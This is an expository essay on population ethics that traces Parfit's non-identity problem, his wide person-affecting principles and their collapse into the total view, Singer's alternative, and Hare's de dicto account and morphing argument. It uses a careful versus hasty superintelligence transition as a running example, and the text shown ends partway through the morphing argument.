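# Wide person-affecting principles and the replacement of one future population by another

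## When a choice decides which people will exist

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy about choices that affect who will live, and how many. Some of its principles are person-affecting: they tie the value of an outcome, or the wrongness of an act, to what is good or bad for people. On a narrow person-affecting principle, an outcome cannot be worse, or an act wrong, unless some particular person ends up worse off. Wide principles drop that requirement. On these principles, it counts against an outcome if the people in it benefit less than the people in another outcome would have, even if they are different people. Philosophers have worked on wide principles since the 1970s, largely to explain what is wrong with letting a worse-off future population exist in place of a better-off one when everyone in the worse-off population has a life worth living.

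Suppose, for example, that governments and companies can develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, either carefully or quickly. If they spend some extra years on safety work, the people living a few centuries later have very good lives. If they hurry, nobody dies as a result, but the early mistakes lead to lasting bad institutions, and the people living a few centuries later have lives about half as good, though still well worth living. People could actually choose the timing, and Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, models it as a trade-off between the safety gained by delay and the deaths that occur in the meantime. That paper counts only the interests of people who already exist, whereas the puzzle here concerns people who come later.

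The careful and the hasty transition would lead to different people existing. A child conceived more than a month earlier or later would be a different child. Parfit (1984) therefore argued in *The Non-Identity Problem* that if choosing one policy over another changes the details of people's lives, then within a century or two nobody in the community would have existed under the other policy.

Consider a woman living in the world that haste produced. She would never have existed if the transition had gone carefully, and her life is worth living, so the haste was not worse for her. It even benefited her if causing someone to exist can benefit that person, which philosophers dispute. The same is true of everyone else in her world. The better-off people who would have followed a careful transition do not exist, so they have lost nothing either. Yet the hasty choice still seems to have made things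 go worse. Parfit called the difficulty of explaining why, when it was worse for nobody, the non-identity problem. In his large-scale version, Depletion, a community uses up its resources, lives slightly better for two centuries, and leaves many later centuries with a much lower quality of life.

### Welfare levels and kinds of choice

Such futures are easier to compare if we give each life a welfare level, a number for how good the whole life is for the person living it. A neutral life has a level of zero. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, in *The structure of critical sets*, define a neutral life as one that is neither better nor worse, from the viewpoint of the person leading it, than a life without any experiences. Lives above zero are worth living, and lives below zero are not. Parfit made the weaker assumption that people's lives can be compared only roughly, so two people might not be exactly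 equally well off even if neither is worse off than the other. Exact numbers are therefore an idealization, but they help show precisely where two theories disagree.

Parfit also classified choices by whether they affect who will exist and how many people there will be. In a same-people choice, the same people will exist whatever anyone does. Suppose someone leaves broken glass in a wood, and a century later it cuts a child who would otherwise have walked through unharmed. The child did not exist when the glass was left, but this creates no puzzle, since the child is worse off than he or she would have been. A same-number choice changes who will exist but not how many, and a different-number choice changes both. Most moral thinking is about same-people choices, which Parfit believed to be much less common than people assume. The AI example is a same-number choice if both futures hold 10 billion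 people, and a different-number choice if, say, the hasty future has more people.

### The narrow principles and the case of Clare

Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, distinguishes two forms of the narrow person-affecting principle. The first is that no outcome is worse than another unless it is worse for someone. The second is that no act is wrong unless it is worse for someone. A person can hold the second without the first by accepting that an act made things go worse while denying that it was wrong.

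Both narrow principles have considerable appeal. It is natural to think that whatever is bad must be bad for somebody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* also credits Jan Narveson with the thought that morality favours "making people happy" and is neutral about "making happy people". But Parfit imagines that everyone could live for a thousand years if they gave up the ability to have children, and that everyone accepts. Human history ends when the last of them dies. According to the narrow principles, this outcome is no worse and nobody has acted wrongly, because there are no later people for whom the ending is worse. Parfit thought this deeply mistaken, though not obviously so, and he used three smaller cases to show why.

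Ruth is pregnant. Her child will die of a disease at forty without a painless treatment, but will live to eighty with it. Sarah is not pregnant, and any child she conceives will have this disease and die at forty, after a life that is likely to be well worth living. Clare is not pregnant either. If she conceives now, her child will have the disease and die at forty, but if she waits two months, she will conceive a different child, who will live to eighty.

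Ruth would clearly act wrongly if she refused the treatment, and the narrow principle about acts allows that verdict, since her refusal would be much worse for her child. Most people think Sarah may have her child, and most think Clare ought to wait. But if Clare does not wait, her child will have a life worth living and would otherwise never have existed. On the narrow principles, then, her choice is not wrong and its outcome is no worse than the alternative.

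Comparing Clare with Sarah strongly suggests that no other complaint can be made on the child's behalf, such as a violated right or a lack of respect. Clare treats her child just as Sarah treats hers, and Sarah does nothing wrong. The only relevant difference is that Clare could easily have had another child who would have lived twice as long. If Clare's act is wrong, it is wrong partly because of a fact about somebody who never exists, and a theory based only on facts about people who do exist cannot include it.

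People who say that Clare's choice was worse for "her child" are right if the phrase covers whichever child she might have had, but the choice was not worse for the particular child she did have. Parfit compared this ambiguity to the one in saying that a general always makes his the winning side. The description is true if the general wins his battles, but also if he changes sides whenever he is about to lose, which takes no military skill. Similarly, the claim about "her child" may be true without amounting to the familiar objection that a choice was bad for someone in particular. Anyone who relies on the claim has to explain why it matters morally.

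Some philosophers accept that Clare does nothing wrong. Boonin (2019), in *Solving the Non-Identity Problem*, takes this view of acts, and Heyd (1992), in *Genethics*, denies that people have a duty to avoid having a less happy child when they could conceive a happier one instead. They accept the verdict on different terms, and the difference matters for the AI example.

Boonin's version of Clare is Wilma, who could take a pill once a day for two months and then conceive a sighted child, but conceives a blind child straight away. According to Parfit, Boonin agrees that such choices can make things go much worse and denies only that they are wrong. Failing to give a small sum that would save a distant child's life also makes things go worse, and many people do not think it wrong. Parfit replied by supposing that the better act would be worse for nobody, would violate nobody's rights and would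 have no other moral flaw. It is then hard to see what could excuse choosing the much worse result. This reply seems right, though it does not settle what anyone must do when the better act requires a large sacrifice. That question is about how much morality can demand, and it arises just as much when the same people will exist whatever we choose. Boonin also concedes that his conclusion is harder to accept for an energy policy that gives a wealthy society slightly better lives and, five hundred years later, kills tens of thousands of people who would not otherwise have existed.

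Heyd's view rests on the idea that people whose existence depends on our choice have no moral standing in that choice. In *The Intractability of the Nonidentity Problem*, Heyd (2009) argues that parents who knowingly choose the worse-off child are repellent because of their character, not because they wrong the child. In *Genethics*, though, he did not draw the same conclusion about energy policy. He argued that some people will exist in the further future whatever we do, and that their human need for clean air, food and water gives them claims on us even though our choices settle who they are. So a hasty AI transition that ruined the conditions of later life could still be criticized on the view he held in 1992.

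Doolabh, Caviola and colleagues (2019), in *Is the non-identity problem relevant to public health and policy?*, explained the problem to 763 respondents recruited through the online magazine Aeon, then asked them about several cases. The respondents were divided on one non-identity case. In another, most judged that lowering the quality of life of future people would be wrong, although no particular person would be worse off. Most also called it harmful, which suggests either that they had not understood the problem or that they do not think of harm as making someone worse off than he or she would have been. The respondents were self-selected, and nearly half had studied philosophy at university, so the result is weak evidence about the general public. It does suggest that people can know about the problem and still think such a choice is wrong.

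### Three test cases

The obvious alternative is the impersonal total view, which doesn't ask for whom an outcome is worse and counts an outcome as better whenever it contains more total welfare. As Thornley describes it, we give each person a number for how good their life is, add up the numbers, and rank populations by the result. The total also equals the number of people multiplied by their average welfare, so the introductory text *Population Ethics* can picture each population as a block whose width represents the number of people and whose height represents their average welfare. The total view compares the areas of the blocks, regardless of who is in them.

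Three cases show how the total view differs from the narrow principle about outcomes. All three leave aside the people alive when the choice is made, who may have a large stake in it.

| Case | One outcome | The other outcome | Total welfare, in billions | Total view | Narrow principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-size | 10 billion people at level 80 | 10 billion different people at level 40 | 800 against 400 | The first is better | Neither is worse |
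| Larger-population | 10 billion people at level 80 | 100 billion different people at level 40 | 800 against 4,000 | The second is better | Neither is worse |
| Addition | 10 billion people at level 80 | The same 10 billion plus 10 billion more, all at level 80 | 800 against 1,600 | The second is better | Neither is worse |

The equal-size case adds numbers to the AI example. On the total view, it is bad to replace the better-off population with the worse-off one, as most people would expect, and Clare ought to wait for the same reason.

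The larger-population case uses the same welfare levels but reverses the verdict. Twenty billion people at level 40 have the same total welfare as 10 billion at level 80, so the total view favours the replacement if it contains more than 20 billion people. With 100 billion, its total welfare is five times that of the original population. Even at level 1, where lives are barely worth living, more than 800 billion people would be better on this view than the original 10 billion. This is an instance of Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of people with very good lives, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living.

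In the addition case nobody's life goes worse, and the total view still ranks the larger population higher because the extra people add 800 billion units of welfare. This ranking is hard to reconcile with Narveson's neutrality about making happy people. The view also becomes very demanding if one adds that people must always bring about the greatest total. Pummer points out in *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem* that it could then require letting everyone now alive suffer enormous losses.

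In 1984 Parfit proposed a more modest principle, Q: if the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, the outcome whose people are worse off is worse. Q gives the expected answer in the equal-size case and in Clare's. But it does not apply to the other two cases, where the numbers differ, and several theories that disagree about those cases all imply Q. Parfit therefore did not regard Q as a solution, and looked for a wider theory that would explain it.

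A wide person-affecting view tries to give such an explanation in terms of what is good for people. To succeed, it must imply that the replacement in the equal-size case is worse or wrong, which the narrow principle cannot do. It must also differ from the total view in some case, such as one of the other two. It might not favour the 100 billion at level 40, or it might treat the extra 10 billion happy people as making the outcome neither better nor worse. A wide view that gives the same verdicts as the total view in every case may still offer a different reason for them, but it would not help anyone who turned to it to escape the larger-population result.

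## Parfit's first wide principle and its equivalence to the total view, 1976–1984

Several years before he published a wide person-affecting principle, Parfit saw that person-affecting principles might lead to the total view. Narveson had argued that morality should be about affecting people for better or worse, partly because a principle about the amount of happiness leads to the total view, which he found repugnant. In *On Doing the Best for Our Children* (1976), Parfit pointed out that Narveson's approach avoids the total view only if conceiving a child cannot affect that child for the better. If it can, a person-affecting principle may also lead to the total view. Parfit granted Narveson's assumption that it cannot, for the sake of argument, and examined the problems this assumption causes.

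Parfit's example was a Short Term Policy, a forerunner of Depletion that makes life slightly better for about three generations and much worse for several later ones. A person-affecting principle supports this policy, because people alive now would gain from it and nobody who ever lives would be worse off. In *Rights, interests, and possible people*, Parfit (1976) identified two ways to avoid this conclusion: accept that conceiving people can benefit or harm them, or adopt an impersonal principle. He developed the impersonal option first.

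### Principle Q and the No-Difference View

In 1976, Parfit considered a forerunner of Principle Q. On this earlier principle, it is worse to make "the resulting people" worse off than "the resulting people" would otherwise have been, where the phrase can refer to different people in each outcome. This implies that a woman in Clare's position ought to wait. But Parfit thought the principle was a cheat, because it treats a group of possible children as if they were one actual child.

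In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) proposed a principle, Q, which directly compares two populations of the same size and ranks the worse-off one lower, without having to pretend that anyone loses anything.

Q has an awkward consequence. Suppose that a 14-year-old girl has a child and gives him a bad start in life, when she could have waited and given a different child a better one. If waiting would have been better, this remains true once her son has grown up, so things would have gone better if he had never existed and the other child had existed instead. Parfit accepted this, and believed he could do so even if he were the son. Q does not imply that the son's existence is bad, or that his mother is irrational if she loves him and does not regret having him.

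Q applies only when the two possible populations are the same size. It does not apply, for example, to a choice between 10 billion people at level 80 and 10 billion and one people at level 40. It is hard to believe that one extra life could remove the objection to replacing the first population with the second, so whatever makes Q true must also cover cases in which the numbers differ. Parfit called the theory that would do this Theory X, and did not claim in *Reasons and Persons* to have found it.

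He did claim to know something about its content. On what he called the No-Difference View, a fall in the quality of life is equally bad whether the same people or different people would exist in the two outcomes. His main argument for this used two medical programmes. Two rare conditions in women can each cause the same handicap in a child. Doctors can treat one during pregnancy. The other is untreatable but disappears within two months, so a woman who has it can avoid the handicap by delaying conception. There is money to test for only one condition. Testing pregnant women would spare 1,000 children a year the handicap. Testing women before conception would mean that each year 1,000 children are born without the handicap, in place of 1,000 different children with it.

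Parfit judged the programmes equally worthwhile, and would have preferred preconception testing if it had achieved results in a few more cases. He reasoned that the same number of people will have the handicap whichever programme the planners cancel. The only difference is that doctors could have cured the people in one group, though those people don't know it. He thought this difference irrelevant because it doesn't make their lives worse than those of the other group.

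A critic could agree that the two groups are equally badly off and still object that cancelling the pregnancy tests deprives 1,000 particular children of a cure each year, while cancelling the other tests deprives no child of anything. Parfit answered that children whom doctors could cure are merely luckier, and have no stronger claim to help. This answer seems to state the disagreement more than settle it. In 2017 Parfit acknowledged that the No-Difference View had not been as generally accepted as he had expected. Many people who have thought about the problem believe that we have some reason to avoid bad effects that are worse for no particular person, but a weaker reason than if they were worse for particular people.

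The No-Difference View is nonetheless a demanding standard for a wide principle, which must give full weight to the replacement of better-off people. Parfit's resource cases show why he tried to meet it by appealing to beneficence, our general reason to benefit people and protect them from harm. In a milder version of Depletion, the people who live centuries later are worse off than others would have been but still much better off than we are. They can hardly claim a right to even better lives. If the same people would exist under either policy, we could object that Depletion denies them large benefits for the sake of small benefits to ourselves. When the policy changes who exists, it denies them nothing, so this objection no longer applies. To restore it in person-affecting terms, we have to count the benefit that other people would have received by existing.

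### The total and average forms of the wide principle

Parfit built his wide principles from three claims. The first is that causing someone to exist with a life worth living benefits that person, and the benefit is greater if the life is more worth living. The second is that, other things being equal, it is wrong to knowingly make the outcome worse. The third is that, other things being equal, an outcome is worse if it is "worse for people".

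"Worse for people" needs a definition when the two outcomes contain different people. The X-people are those who would exist in outcome X, and the Y-people are those who would exist in outcome Y. In Parfit's wide sense, X is worse for people if X would be less good for the X-people than Y would be for the Y-people. A careful transition to superintelligence would benefit the people who came after it more than a hasty transition would benefit the different people who came after that one, so the hasty transition has the worse outcome even though it is worse for no particular person.

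The principle compares a good that one particular person would receive with a good that another particular person would receive, so Parfit denied that it was another verbal trick with "her child". He also thought that it extended ordinary beneficence naturally. If existing can be a benefit, we need a view about how much that benefit matters, and we cannot get one from familiar cases of helping people who already exist.

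When the numbers differ, "less good for" is ambiguous, and Parfit distinguished two principles:

- On the Wide Total Principle, X is worse if the total net benefit to the X-people is smaller than the total net benefit to the Y-people.
- On the Wide Average Principle, X is worse if the average net benefit per person is smaller.

In 2017 Parfit wrote that he had originally considered only the total form, which by then he called collective. He misremembered, since the 1984 text defines both forms and discusses the average one at some length. In 1984 he had not yet combined concern for the total benefit with concern for the benefit to each person in a single wide principle.

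### Deriving the collapse

A wide view collapses into the impersonal total view if the two give the same verdict in every case. The Wide Total Principle collapses in this way once we assign numbers to the benefits.

Suppose that n people exist in outcome X, with welfare levels w₁, w₂ and so on up to wₙ. Parfit's first claim makes the benefit of existing greater as a life becomes more worth living. A neutral life, at level zero, gives a person no net benefit. The simplest measure that fits these claims is the welfare level itself, so someone at level 80 receives 80 units of benefit, and someone at level −10 bears a burden of 10. The total net benefit to the X-people is therefore

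w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ,

which is also the total welfare in X. The same calculation works for Y. It follows that the X-people together benefit more than the Y-people exactly when X contains more welfare than Y. This holds however many people there are, and whether or not any of them exist in both outcomes.

The three test cases show what this means, and how the average form differs.

| Case | Total benefit, in billions | Wide Total Principle | Average benefit | Wide Average Principle |
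|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-size | 800 against 400 | The first is better | 80 against 40 | The first is better |
| Larger-population | 800 against 4,000 | The second is better | 80 against 40 | The first is better |
| Addition | 800 against 1,600 | The second is better | 80 against 80 | Neither is better |

The total form explains what is wrong with the replacement when the two populations are the same size, but justifies it when the worse-off population is ten times as large. The average form looks much more promising because it implies that both replacements are wrong and that adding happy people in the last case is neither better nor worse.

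That neutrality depends on the numbers chosen, though. If the extra 10 billion people were at level 79, the average form would imply that their existence made the outcome worse, although their lives would be excellent and nobody else would lose anything. The average form also coincides with the impersonal view that ranks outcomes by average welfare, which Parfit thought indefensible. He imagined one hell in which ten innocent people suffer agony for fifty years, and another in which ten million suffer equally severe agony for fifty years minus a day. The average view implies that the second hell is better because each person suffers for one day less, even though it contains almost a million times as much suffering.

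### The Repugnant Conclusion

Parfit rejected the total form because it leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, just as the total view does. If n people live at level w, and e is any level above zero, however small, then more than n × w ÷ e people at level e have a greater total. Parfit compared this to how the greatest mass of milk might be in a heap of bottles that each contain a single drop.

On the Wide Total Principle, the members of the huge population each benefit very little, but together they benefit the most. Similarly, few people would dispute that giving two people forty more good years each provides a greater total benefit than giving one other person fifty. Parfit thought that adding up small benefits in this way led to an unacceptable conclusion when the choice was whether to create the people who would receive them.

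Parfit rejected the reply that we can ignore the huge population because nobody could ever bring it about. He answered that only a lack of resources prevents it, and that we can easily imagine the case, since we know what it would be for one life to be barely worth living and only have to suppose that there are very many such lives. He contrasted this with Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a being who gains so much from resources that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone else to it. We may be unable to imagine a life millions of times better than any we know, so our reaction to the monster may not be worth much.

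The Wide Total Principle gives the same verdicts as the total view, so it cannot be used to escape the Repugnant Conclusion. A second, weaker objection is that the principle merely gives the total view a new justification. This is not obviously a fault, since a view can gain a great deal from a better justification.

Restating the total view as the Wide Total Principle does seem to gain something. Parfit illustrated the standard objection to the total view with a passage by Mackaye, who compared sentient beings to boilers chosen for how efficiently they turn coal into steam. The total view can seem to treat people as mere containers or producers of value. The Wide Total Principle avoids this objection because it values welfare as something good for the people who have it. Parfit concluded that the new form made the Repugnant Conclusion harder to resist, because it is fairly easy to deny that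 more happiness would always be better, but harder to deny that it would be better if "people were benefited more".

The change may not amount to much, since the sums are identical. Parfit remarked in an endnote that the total view is personal in one sense and impersonal in another. It makes the value of an outcome equal to the sum of its value to the people in it, but how good each person's life is makes no difference as long as the sum stays the same. Someone who cares about people, and not merely about quantities of welfare, may find the second fact more important.

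### Ways to block the derivation

The principle's equivalence to the total view depends on four assumptions: that existing can be a benefit, that each person's benefit is measured from zero, that benefits add up, and that everyone in each outcome counts. Rejecting any one of them can avoid the equivalence, but each rejection has a drawback.

Parfit thought it defensible to deny that existing is a benefit. The usual argument is that we benefit people only by doing what is better for them than the alternative, and never existing would not have been worse for anyone. John Broome argued similarly in the 1990s that it cannot be better for a person to live than never to have lived. Nils Holtug and Gustaf Arrhenius have argued instead that existing can be better for a person who exists, even though never existing would not have been worse for that person. If Broome is right, a principle that counts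 existence as a benefit seems to be person-affecting only in name.

Parfit had already suggested the reply that coming to exist may be good for someone even if it is not better for that person than never existing. He argued that saving a person's life just after it has started can benefit that person, so it would be odd to insist that starting the life could not. He did not regard this argument as conclusive, and returned to it at length in 2017. But denying that coming to exist can benefit someone would not rescue the wide principle, because only people who exist in both outcomes would then count. Both wide principles would coincide with the narrow one, and there would again be nothing wrong with the replacement in the equal-size case.

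The assumption that everyone's benefit is measured from zero matters when some people exist in both outcomes. We would not normally say that a policy gives someone 80 units of benefit if they would have been at level 80 without it. Parfit therefore also considered versions closer to ordinary usage, in which the benefit to someone who exists either way is the difference the choice makes to their level.

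This does break the equivalence. Suppose that 10 billion people could live at level 80, or the same people could live at level 60 alongside 10 billion others at level 30. The total view ranks the larger population higher, by 900 billion units to 800 billion. On the revised principle, choosing the larger population gives its members a net benefit of 100 billion, because the additional people gain 300 billion and the people who exist either way lose 200 billion. Choosing the smaller population gives its members 200 billion, so the revised principle ranks it higher. But the revised principle still agrees with the total view in all three test cases. In the first two, the outcomes have no people in common, and in the addition case the people in common neither gain nor lose.

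The revised principles also contradict themselves. Parfit showed this for the average form with three populations at welfare levels 100, 76 and 58, each twice the size of the one before and including everyone in it. Moving from the first to the second costs the original people 24 each and gives an equal number of new people 76 each, for an average benefit of 26. Keeping the first would benefit the original people by only 24 each, so the second is better. The third is better than the second by the same reasoning, with average benefits of 20 and 18. But moving directly from the first to the third gives an average benefit of 33, while keeping the first gives 42, so the first is better than the third.

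Another response accepts that existing can benefit people but denies that the sum of these benefits determines how good an outcome is. Besides averaging, Parfit examined the idea that extra happy lives have value only up to some limit in any period. If the first extra life had a value of 1 and each later one had half the value of the one before, the total could never exceed 2. Such a limit avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, provided that quality of life also matters. But a similar limit on the badness of lives full of suffering is very implausible, and limiting only the value of happy lives has strange results.

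Parfit considered an enormous population in which everyone has an excellent life except one person in every ten billion, who has a disease that makes life worse than nothing. If all these people live in the same century, the value of the good lives reaches its limit while the badness of the others keeps growing, and the outcome is very bad. If the same people are spread across many centuries, with ten billion in each, the outcome is very good. Parfit called this the Absurd Conclusion and could not believe it.

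The remaining assumption is that everyone counts, which Peter Singer had dropped in the 1970s. As Parfit reconstructed Singer's proposal, we take the number of people who will exist whichever policy we adopt, and compare how well off that many of the best-off people would be under each policy. In the larger-population case, we compare 10 billion people at level 80 with 10 billion of the people at level 40, so the replacement is worse. In the addition case, we compare two groups of 10 billion at level 80, so the comparison counts neither for nor against the extra people.

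So Singer's proposal succeeds on all three test cases. Parfit's objection was that it leads in a circle when there are more than two options. Numbers make this easier to see:

- Population A has 10 billion people at an average level of 80.
- Population B has 20 billion, half at level 85 and half at level 60.
- Population C has 40 billion, half at level 75 and half at level 50.

B is better than A, because its best-off 10 billion are at level 85. C is better than B, because its best-off 20 billion are at level 75, while the average in B is 72.5. Yet A is better than C, because the best-off 10 billion in C are at level 75. The ranking is circular because the number of people compared varies.

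Singer hoped that such cases would not come up in practice, but Parfit thought his own example realistic, since it assumes only that some people are luckier than others and that the quality of life falls as a population grows. Singer also had a version that always uses the smallest number of people who could exist under any available policy. This version gives consistent advice from a fixed starting point. But once a generation has followed the advice and grown, the smallest possible next generation is larger too, so the comparison changes. If each generation applied the principle afresh, the population would keep growing and the quality of life would keep falling. Parfit observed that this is close to the result that had led Singer to reject the total view.

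## Duties to whoever will exist: Hare's de dicto account, 2007–2013

Parfit's wide principles compare the benefits that different people would receive by existing. In *Voices from another world*, Caspar Hare (2007) reconsidered the claim that Clare's choice is worse for "her child". Parfit had regarded this claim as a verbal trick, but Hare argued that it is sometimes a genuine moral objection. His comparison doesn't require existence to be a benefit.

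### Two readings of "worse for her child"

The claim that Clare's choice is worse for her child is false if "her child" is read de re ("about the thing"), as referring to the particular child she conceives. It is true if the phrase is read de dicto ("about what is said"), as referring to whoever fits the description. Harrington (2022), in *Assessing the Person-Affecting Approach to the Non-Identity Problem*, gives the example of a secret service agent's duty to protect the president of the United States. This duty is naturally read de dicto because it passes from one president to the next.

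Making things better de dicto often does not matter. Hare borrowed a joke from Narveson in which Zsa Zsa boasts that she keeps her husband young and healthy by getting a new one every five years. Similarly, someone who befriends a cancer patient makes things de dicto worse for the health of "my newest friend", because the newest friend would otherwise have been someone healthy. Nobody should choose friends on that basis. Hare agreed with Parfit about such cases, but thought that some de dicto comparisons matter.

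One reason to look for duties to whoever will exist was the failure of moral actualism, the view that only an act's effects on actual people determine its moral status. Suppose a couple could have a child whose life would contain nothing but suffering. If they have the child, its suffering counts and they have acted wrongly. If they don't, the child is not an actual person, so actualism gives no reason to think having it would have been wrong. The act's moral status therefore depends on whether they perform it, so actualism can't help them decide.

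Actualism can also create obligations that people cannot fail to meet. Suppose that existing with a good life is a benefit. Whether Clare conceives now or waits, only the interests of the child she actually has count, and her choice benefits that child. Whatever she does is therefore what she ought to have done. Hare took such consequences to show that actualism is false, so people who never exist must somehow matter to what we should do. In Hare's summary, it sometimes matters what would have happened to the person in your position, even if that person never exists.

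### The safety officer

Hare's main example was Tess, a state official who regulates car safety. She makes people wear seat belts, and a year later the injuries in accidents are less severe. But fastening a belt delays each journey by a few seconds, and accidents depend on split-second timing, so most of that year's victims would have had no accident without the rule. A critic could therefore tell Tess that she has made things much worse for the people she had a duty to help.

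As Hare described it, Tess's job was to make last year's victims healthier, taken together, than the people who would otherwise have been the victims, and she has obviously done it well. Harrington identifies two conditions that make this de dicto duty relevant, and Tess meets both. She has a special responsibility for the people who fit a certain description, and she cannot fulfil it by making things better for particular victims, because any rule she introduces changes who the victims are. Clare is in the same position, because parents should care about their children's health and her decision about when to conceive determines which child she has.

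Hare held that Clare has a duty to avoid an outcome that is de dicto worse for her child's health. This objection to her choice doesn't imply that the outcome is worse overall. His account is therefore mainly about which acts are wrong, whereas Parfit's wide principle ranks outcomes.

Valentina Urbanek objected in 2010 that Tess's responsibility is really to drivers. The seat belt rule makes a fatal accident less likely for each particular driver, so Tess has made things de re better for them, even if some later have accidents they would otherwise have avoided. This is a simpler explanation of why Tess did well. But it wouldn't help with the equal-size case, because nobody exists in both futures and so nobody's prospects could improve.

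Boonin went further, arguing that it makes sense for a safety officer like Tess to care about how much accident victims lose, but not about how healthy they end up. Suppose one safety rule would lead to an accident that lowers Jack's health from 100 to 90, and another to an accident that lowers Jill's from 80 to 75. Tess should choose the rule that leads to Jill's accident if she wants the victim to lose as little as possible. She should choose the other rule if she wants the victim to end up as healthy as possible, simply because Jack was healthier to begin with. But neither of Clare's possible children would lose anything by coming to exist. To criticize Clare, we have to compare how healthy the children would end up, and Tess's case gives us no reason to do that.

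Janet Malek replied that Boonin's argument is circular because he assumes the de re reading when he asks what Clare's child would lose. Her objection is fair, but Hare still lacks an independent example in which final levels of health matter.

Räsänen (2023), in *Defending the de dicto approach to the non-identity problem*, describes a water inspector who has to send contaminated water either to a rich suburb, where it would lower the victims' health from 100 to 90, or to a poor district, where it would lower it from 80 to 75. Räsänen thinks the inspector should send it to the suburb, so that the victims end up as healthy as possible. Many people may agree, but perhaps only because the people in the poor district are already worse off. That is a reason to protect particular people who exist now, and it doesn't depend on who fills the role of victim.

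Boonin also argued that a concern with final levels has strange results in other cases. A new doctor with twice as many applicants as places would have to accept the healthiest ones, since this would be best for the health of "my patients". Räsänen answers that the doctor is deciding whom to benefit, while the water inspector is deciding whom to protect from harm, and that choices about having children are more like the inspector's. It's hard to see why they would be if the child would have a good life, since Clare isn't exposing anyone to a danger they could have escaped.

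Harrington suggests a swimming coach instead. The coach announces a demanding selection standard two years in advance, which changes how swimmers train and therefore who qualifies. He can still do well by "his athlete" by making sure that whoever gets the place is as fit as possible. David Wasserman had objected to a similar example, arguing that a coach owes it to the team and its fans, not to the players, to choose good players. Harrington stipulates that there is no team and there are no fans, but a coach who picks the fastest swimmer still seems to do so to win. None of these analogies is as convincing as the judgement that Clare ought to wait, so they add little support to it.

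### What people now owe to the people of 2150

The same reasoning applies when "her child" is replaced with "the people alive in 2150". If one policy leaves those people at level 40 and another would have led to different people at level 80, the first is de dicto worse for the people of 2150, although it is worse for none of them. In this equal-size case, the replacement is wrong on Hare's account as long as present people have a duty to whoever will be alive then.

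It isn't obvious that people alive now have a similar duty to whoever will exist in 2150. Parents usually decide to have a child and then care for that child for years, and Tess, in Hare's example, accepted a job whose description mentions accident victims. Most people alive now will never meet the people of 2150 and did not agree to look after them.

Public office could fill part of the gap. A minister in charge of a reservoir is responsible to whoever drinks from it, including people who drink from it long after the minister retires. Governments making long-lasting decisions about energy or AI might have a similar responsibility to whoever lives with the results. But this would cover only officials and the matters in their charge, so a private company that changed the future just as much would escape criticism.

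We could instead base the duty on power, since people now can greatly affect how well the people of 2150 live. But power alone cannot be enough, because we also have power over how healthy our newest friend is. Or we could say that everyone has a general reason to want future people to live well, whoever they are. This is plausible, but it is very close to Parfit's Principle Q, and the idea of a role then explains little of the duty.

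*Have We Solved the Non-Identity Problem?* accepts that morality may include an impersonal principle of beneficence such as Q, but denies that this principle alone can account for cases of pollution and future generations. People who share that doubt have a reason to look for a duty owed to whoever lives later, which may explain what the principle cannot. Hare's account explains how such a duty could apply before anyone knows who those people will be, but not why everyone alive now would have it.

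The duty also changes once particular people fill a role. A father of three cannot do his duty to "his children" by replacing them with healthier adopted ones. So a de dicto duty to the people of 2150 would apply to decisions that determine who those people will be, and concern for particular people would replace it afterwards.

### When the numbers differ

Hare described Tess's goal as making the victims healthier "collectively speaking". This is clear enough if the number of victims is the same either way and all of them are less badly hurt under one rule. If the numbers differ, we need a way to combine the victims' lives into a single measure of how well they fare as a group.

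"Better for the people of 2150" could mean either that their average welfare is higher or that their total welfare is higher. In the three test cases, the people of 2150 include everyone whose welfare is at stake, so comparing averages gives the same verdicts as the average view, and comparing totals gives the same verdicts as the total view. The larger-population replacement is therefore worse if we compare averages and better if we compare totals.

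Tess's own job shows what is wrong with averaging. Suppose 100 people would have accidents and lose 50 units of health each. If Tess caused 900 more people to have minor accidents, losing 10 units each, the average loss would fall from 50 to 14. Nobody would say that she had done well by accident victims. We naturally add up the losses, which rise from 5,000 to 14,000 units. But if we also add up the welfare in future lives, the account becomes the total view.

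The two rules also disagree about the addition case, but a defender of Hare could avoid both rules there by treating the original people and the extra people separately. The original 10 billion people exist at level 80 either way, so nothing changes for them. The extra people fill a role that nobody fills in the smaller population, so they have no counterpart there to be compared with. Hare's kind of objection then gives no reason for or against adding them.

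This neutrality fits Narveson's view that morality doesn't require making happy people. But it would also apply to adding 10 billion people at level −40, since their role would be just as empty if they did not exist. Most people think there is a strong reason not to create miserable lives, even if there is none to create happy ones. Räsänen relies on this asymmetry, but it is an extra assumption that does not follow from concern for whoever fills a role.

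Treating the groups separately also shows how much the verdict depends on the description we choose. Suppose everyone is at level 60 in one future, and another has the same number of different people, half at level 90 and half at level 20. "The best-off half of the people in 2150" do better in the unequal future, and "the worst-off half" do better in the equal one. With enough ingenuity, we could find a description to support almost any verdict. Hare could reply that only descriptions attached to a real responsibility count, such as "her child" but not "my newest friend". That is a good reply for parents and safety officers, but for the people of 2150 it leaves unanswered what the responsibility is and where it comes from.

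### The morphing argument

Hare later argued from concern for particular people to a preference for better-off populations, whoever is in them. This argument doesn't depend on roles. He first published it in *The ethics of morphing* (2009), and it became central to his book *The Limits of Kindness* (2013).

The argument assumes that a minimally decent person prefers one outcome to another if the first is better for someone and worse for nobody. It also assumes that each of us could have been very slightly different in any respect and still have been the same person. You could have been a millimetre taller, for example.

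In the equal-size case, we can pair each person in the worse-off population with one person in the better-off population. Suppose one pair is Jack, at level 40, and Jill, at level 80. We can then construct a series of possible worlds that starts with Jack's. In the second world, the corresponding person is almost exactly like Jack but slightly more like Jill, and is at level 40.1. In the third, the person is a little more like Jill again, and is at level 40.2. After 400 such steps, the person is Jill, at level 80. If we do this for all 10 billion pairs at once, one population gradually turns into the other.

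Neighbouring worlds differ so little that they contain the same people, and everyone is slightly better off in the later one. (Hare usually put this in terms of counterparts, people in other possible worlds who are similar enough to stand in for us.) A decent person therefore prefers each world to the one before it. Rational preferences are transitive, so a rational person who prefers B to A and C to B also prefers C to A. So a decent and rational person prefers the last world to the first, even though no one exists in both.

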